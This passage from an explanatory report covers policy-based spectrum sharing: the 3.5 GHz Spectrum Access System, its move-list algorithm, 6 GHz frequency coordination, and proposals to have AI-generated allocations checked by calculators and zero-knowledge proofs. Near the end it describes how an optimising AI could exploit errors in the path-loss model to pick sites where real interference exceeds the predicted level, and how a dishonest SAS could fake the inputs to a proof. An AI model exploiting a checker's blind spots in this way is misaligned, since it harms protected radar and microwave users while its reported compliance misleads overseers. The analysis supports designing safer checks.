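*Efficient Dynamic Spectrum Access Implementation* (Perich, Morgan and colleagues, 2010) describes adding XG's software to several military radios. MAINGATE, a system that links different military networks, ran all of it. Two radios from Thales and Harris had too little computing power for the policy reasoner, so a separate computer worked out the permitted frequency ranges, which operators loaded onto the radios. Network management software did the same job for the US Army's EPLRS-XF radio. A radio can easily follow a list of frequencies, but someone has to replace the list when the rules or the radio's location change.

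Other researchers made the reasoning more efficient. *Policy Reasoning for Spectrum Agile Radios* presents BRESAP, which stores policies as a binary decision diagram. When BRESAP refuses a request, one of its algorithms can work out what the radio must change. That algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of variables in the diagram.

Testing was harder. In *Testing of Policy-Based Dynamic Spectrum Access Radios*, US Army and Navy researchers Boksiner, Chang and colleagues say a key open issue is how to test whether such radios avoid interference.

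The engineering association IEEE published a standard policy language in 2020 but found it "too limiting" and is revising it. The language was designed to check a transmission the radio has already chosen. IEEE wants a policy engine that can also return a set of acceptable choices, which CoRaL's conditional replies already did in part.

IEEE has also standardised machine-readable models of how a system uses spectrum, called spectrum consumption models, and the calculations for deciding whether two systems are compatible. The current version of the standard (IEEE, 2025) doesn't specify how accurate the models must be, so two systems may pass the compatibility calculations and still interfere.

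### The Spectrum Access System

Since 2020, the United States has used central calculators to share the band from 3550 to 3700 MHz between military radars, many of them on ships, and commercial networks. Each calculator is a Spectrum Access System (SAS), and private companies run them under rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The rules appear in eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015), part of the online code of US federal regulations, and set three levels of priority:

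| Level | Users | Protected from |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | Military radars, satellite earth stations and some older broadband networks | Both other levels |
| Priority access | Holders of a ten-year licence for a 10 MHz channel in one county | General users and other licence holders |
| General access | Other users with certified equipment | Nobody |

Each county can have at most seven priority licences, and one company can hold at most four. A base station registers its location, antenna height and other details with an SAS, which then assigns it a channel and a maximum power. Power is capped at 30 dBm per 10 MHz for small stations and 47 dBm, or about 50 watts, for larger ones.

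Several limits apply to total interference. Inside a priority licence holder's protected area, the combined signal from other stations on the same channel may not exceed −80 dBm per 10 MHz. For certain satellite earth stations, the SAS adds up the signals from all stations on the same frequencies within 150 km, and the median total may not exceed −129 dBm per MHz.

Shipborne radars need faster protection because they move. When coastal sensors detect a radar, they notify the SAS, which then has 300 seconds to confirm that the affected base stations have stopped transmitting or changed frequency. Each station must obey within 60 seconds of receiving the instruction. For some military sites, the SAS instead reads an online schedule. The FCC ordered companies to use this schedule in 2023, according to Communications Daily (2024). The Wireless Innovation Forum (2025), the industry group that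 writes the band's technical standards, says the SAS checks this kind of portal at least every two minutes.

### Choosing which stations to switch off

When a radar appears, the SAS uses a standard algorithm to produce a "move list" of stations that must leave the channel. The algorithm considers only stations within a set distance of the radar's area. *Spectrum Sharing Dynamic Protection Area Neighborhoods for Radio Astronomy* (2023) explains that including every registered station would be intractable and unnecessary.

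The algorithm sorts the stations from weakest to strongest according to the median interference each causes at a protected point. It then keeps as many as it can, starting with the weakest, without exceeding the limit. Suppose the limit is −98 dBm and three stations arrive at −106, −100 and −99 dBm:

| Stations kept | Total | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | −106 dBm | Yes |
| Weakest two | −99 dBm | Yes |
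| All three | −96 dBm | No |

The strongest station goes on the move list. The SAS repeats this for every protected point and every direction the radar might point. A station must move if it is on any of these lists.

The real calculation is harder because path loss varies. The standard algorithm requires the 95th percentile of total interference to stay within the limit, so the modelled total may exceed it in 5% of cases. The reference program for testing an SAS estimates this percentile from random samples, so two runs can produce different lists, as Souryal and Nguyen point out in *Deterministic Move Lists for Federal Incumbent Protection in the CBRS Band*. They propose replacing the samples with calculated upper and lower bounds. Using an upper bound on interference is sound within the model, but it may lead to more stations being switched off than necessary, much as a sound network verifier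 can raise false alarms.

Several companies run SASs, which must all protect the same radars. The SASs exchange data every night so that each can calculate the total interference from all stations. *Independent Calculation of "Move Lists"* (Souryal and Nguyen, 2021) proposes a simpler method that lets each SAS manage only its own stations while the combined interference still meets the limit.

A company must pass certification tests before its SAS can operate. The Wireless Innovation Forum delivered the test code in 2018 to the government laboratory the FCC had chosen to run the tests, according to Critical Comms' *US CBRS one step closer to launch* (2018). The forum also published the code. The tests can show that an SAS follows the standard calculation, but not that the calculation predicts interference correctly.

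### Changing the model

In June 2024, the agency that manages the federal government's spectrum asked the FCC to allow a less cautious model. NTIA's *Promoting Investment in the 3550-3700 MHz Band* (2024) lists three changes:

- An SAS can assume that a station transmits for 80% of the time and that the network carries 20% of its full load. Since 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the calculation uses 8 dB less power for each station.
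- It can use the median path loss from a standard terrain model.
- It can add the median loss from clutter, such as buildings, for stations with antennas no more than 6 metres high that are at least 250 metres from the radar's area.

The FCC agreed and later approved the certified companies' use of the new model, according to the Wireless Innovation Forum's *Evolution of CBRS Webinar* (2024). NTIA expected the number of people living outside the zones where radars can interrupt service to rise from 168 million to 240 million.

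The 8 dB change alone would make the two transmitters in the first example pass. Their calculated total would fall from −97 to −105 dBm, below the limit of −98 dBm, although the transmitters had not changed. The new figure is reasonable for an average over time and many stations. But if both transmitters were fully loaded at once, their average power would be 7 dB higher than the model assumes, which would bring the total up to the limit.

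The older model may have been too cautious. Researchers compared predictions with measurements from a working network in another band that commercial networks share with the US military. Improvements to the model lowered its predictions by more than 10 dB, according to *AWS-3 Spectrum Sharing Assessment Process Improvement* (2022). An error of 5 dB is therefore quite plausible.

NTIA calls the sharing of the 3.5 GHz band successful, but its letter gives no measurements of interference to radars. Independent evidence has been slow to arrive. *CBRS SEA Task 1 Test Plan Community Briefing* (2024) shows that in September 2024, more than four years after full commercial service began, NASCTN, a government test network, was still drafting part of its plan for measuring how well the sharing works.

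The FCC's *Promoting Investment in the 3550–3700 MHz Band* (2024) also proposed wider changes to the band's rules, but the rules in force in mid-June 2026 list no amendments after 2020. The change to the interference model therefore took effect without any change to the rules, which still forbid harmful interference to radars whatever an SAS calculates.

### Automated frequency coordination at 6 GHz

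A similar kind of calculator protects existing users of the 6 GHz band from Wi-Fi and other unlicensed devices. These users include fixed microwave links, satellite services, broadcasters and radio telescopes. Low-power devices can operate indoors at up to 30 dBm without coordination. Devices that use the higher "standard" power must first ask an automated frequency coordination (AFC) system which channels and power levels they may use at their location. The FCC has approved seven of these systems for commercial operation, according to a notice cited in *Sensing and Stopping Interfering Secondary Users* (2025).

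Under the FCC's 2020 rules, an AFC system chooses its path loss model by distance. It assumes an unobstructed path up to 30 metres, uses a statistical model from there to one kilometre, and uses a terrain model with clutter beyond that. The Wireless Innovation Forum's *Propagation Models and Interference* (2019) reports that measured path loss changes rapidly where a clear line of sight gives way to an obstructed one. A wrong assumption about whether a building blocks the path can therefore cause a large error in the predicted loss.

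The 2020 rules limit a device's interference to 6 dB below the microwave receiver's own noise, or about a quarter of the noise power. Unlike an SAS, an AFC system checks each device separately. Four devices that each just pass could together produce interference as strong as the receiver's noise. The simpler check is reasonable if one nearby device usually causes most of the interference, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the total.

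### Checking an AI's assignments

An AI system could propose channels, powers and beams, and a calculator like an SAS could check them before any station transmits. Adding up the interference from a proposed assignment is simple arithmetic, whereas finding a good assignment may require searching a vast number of combinations. The AI can do the search without anyone having to trust it. How strong the check is depends on the property:

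| Property | Type of check |
|---|---|
| The channel is in a permitted band | Exact |
| The assigned power is within the cap | Exact |
| The station is in a permitted area | Exact for the registered location, which may be wrong by up to 50 metres |
| No two priority licence holders share a channel in one county | Exact |
| Total interference stays within the limit | Statistical, because path loss is an estimate |
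| No radar is using the channel | Depends on sensors or on the military's schedule |

*zkSAS* (Purbasha, Alom and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for checking an allocation without seeing it. The constraints are written as formulas, including a channel limit for each user and limits on total interference. The SAS then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which an auditor can use to verify that the formulas hold without learning who uses which channel. A station can use a similar proof to verify that it belonged on a move list. The method doesn't involve AI, but it would work equally well for an AI's allocation, because the proof concerns only the result.

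On a small test blockchain, verifying the proofs for an allocation took between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, regardless of the number of users. Generating the proofs took longer as the number of users and counties grew. The auditor's part of the work grows the slowest, which suits a regulator that has to check many allocations.

However, the proof has a serious gap because the SAS supplies the signal strengths and interference limits as secret inputs. A public code ties the proof to one set of channel assignments, but nothing in the published design ties it to the correct signal strengths or limits. A dishonest SAS could enter signal strengths that were too low and still produce a valid proof. An auditor would need a separate way to confirm these inputs, such as publishing the limits and requiring the SAS to prove that it used an approved path loss model. Even then, the proof would inherit that model's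 errors.

An AI could also exploit those errors without intending to cheat. Suppose the real path loss is 130 dB at every possible site for a new station, but the model's estimates range from 125 to 135 dB. An AI that looks for the site with the highest permitted power will choose one where the estimate is 135 dB, and interference there will be 5 dB higher than predicted. An AI that is better at searching will find such sites more reliably. An operator can leave a safety margin or correct the model with measurements. The US rules already require base stations to report received signal levels if an SAS requests them.

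### Power and beams in 5G

ARIA's original plan proposed 5G beam and subchannel allocation as a possible demonstration of guaranteed-safe AI. Beams are harder to check than channels because the gain G changes with direction. If a transmitter in the first example pointed a beam with 15 dB of gain at the protected receiver, the signal there would rise from −100 to −85 dBm, 13 dB above the limit.

A 5G base station can change beams many times a second, too fast for a central calculator to approve each change. The calculator can instead check every beam and power setting in advance and give the AI a list of safe combinations. Each station also needs its own share of the interference limit, since neighbouring stations may choose their strongest permitted beams at once. With two stations and a limit of −98 dBm, each could contribute up to about −101.1 dBm. The AI could then choose freely from the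 list, but some capacity would be wasted whenever one station wasn't transmitting. Reflections from buildings can still send part of a beam in directions the antenna model doesn't predict.

A 5G controller could combine a filter with training, like the drone controller in the previous section. The filter would enforce bands and power caps and block forbidden beams, while the controller would learn to improve throughput and energy use.

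Existing US rules would let an AI do part of the work of sharing spectrum in the 3.5 GHz band. According to Purbasha and colleagues, companies may use their own allocation algorithms if the results are substantially similar to the standard method's. But when a radar appears, every Spectrum Access System (SAS) must use the standard algorithm to decide which stations to suspend.
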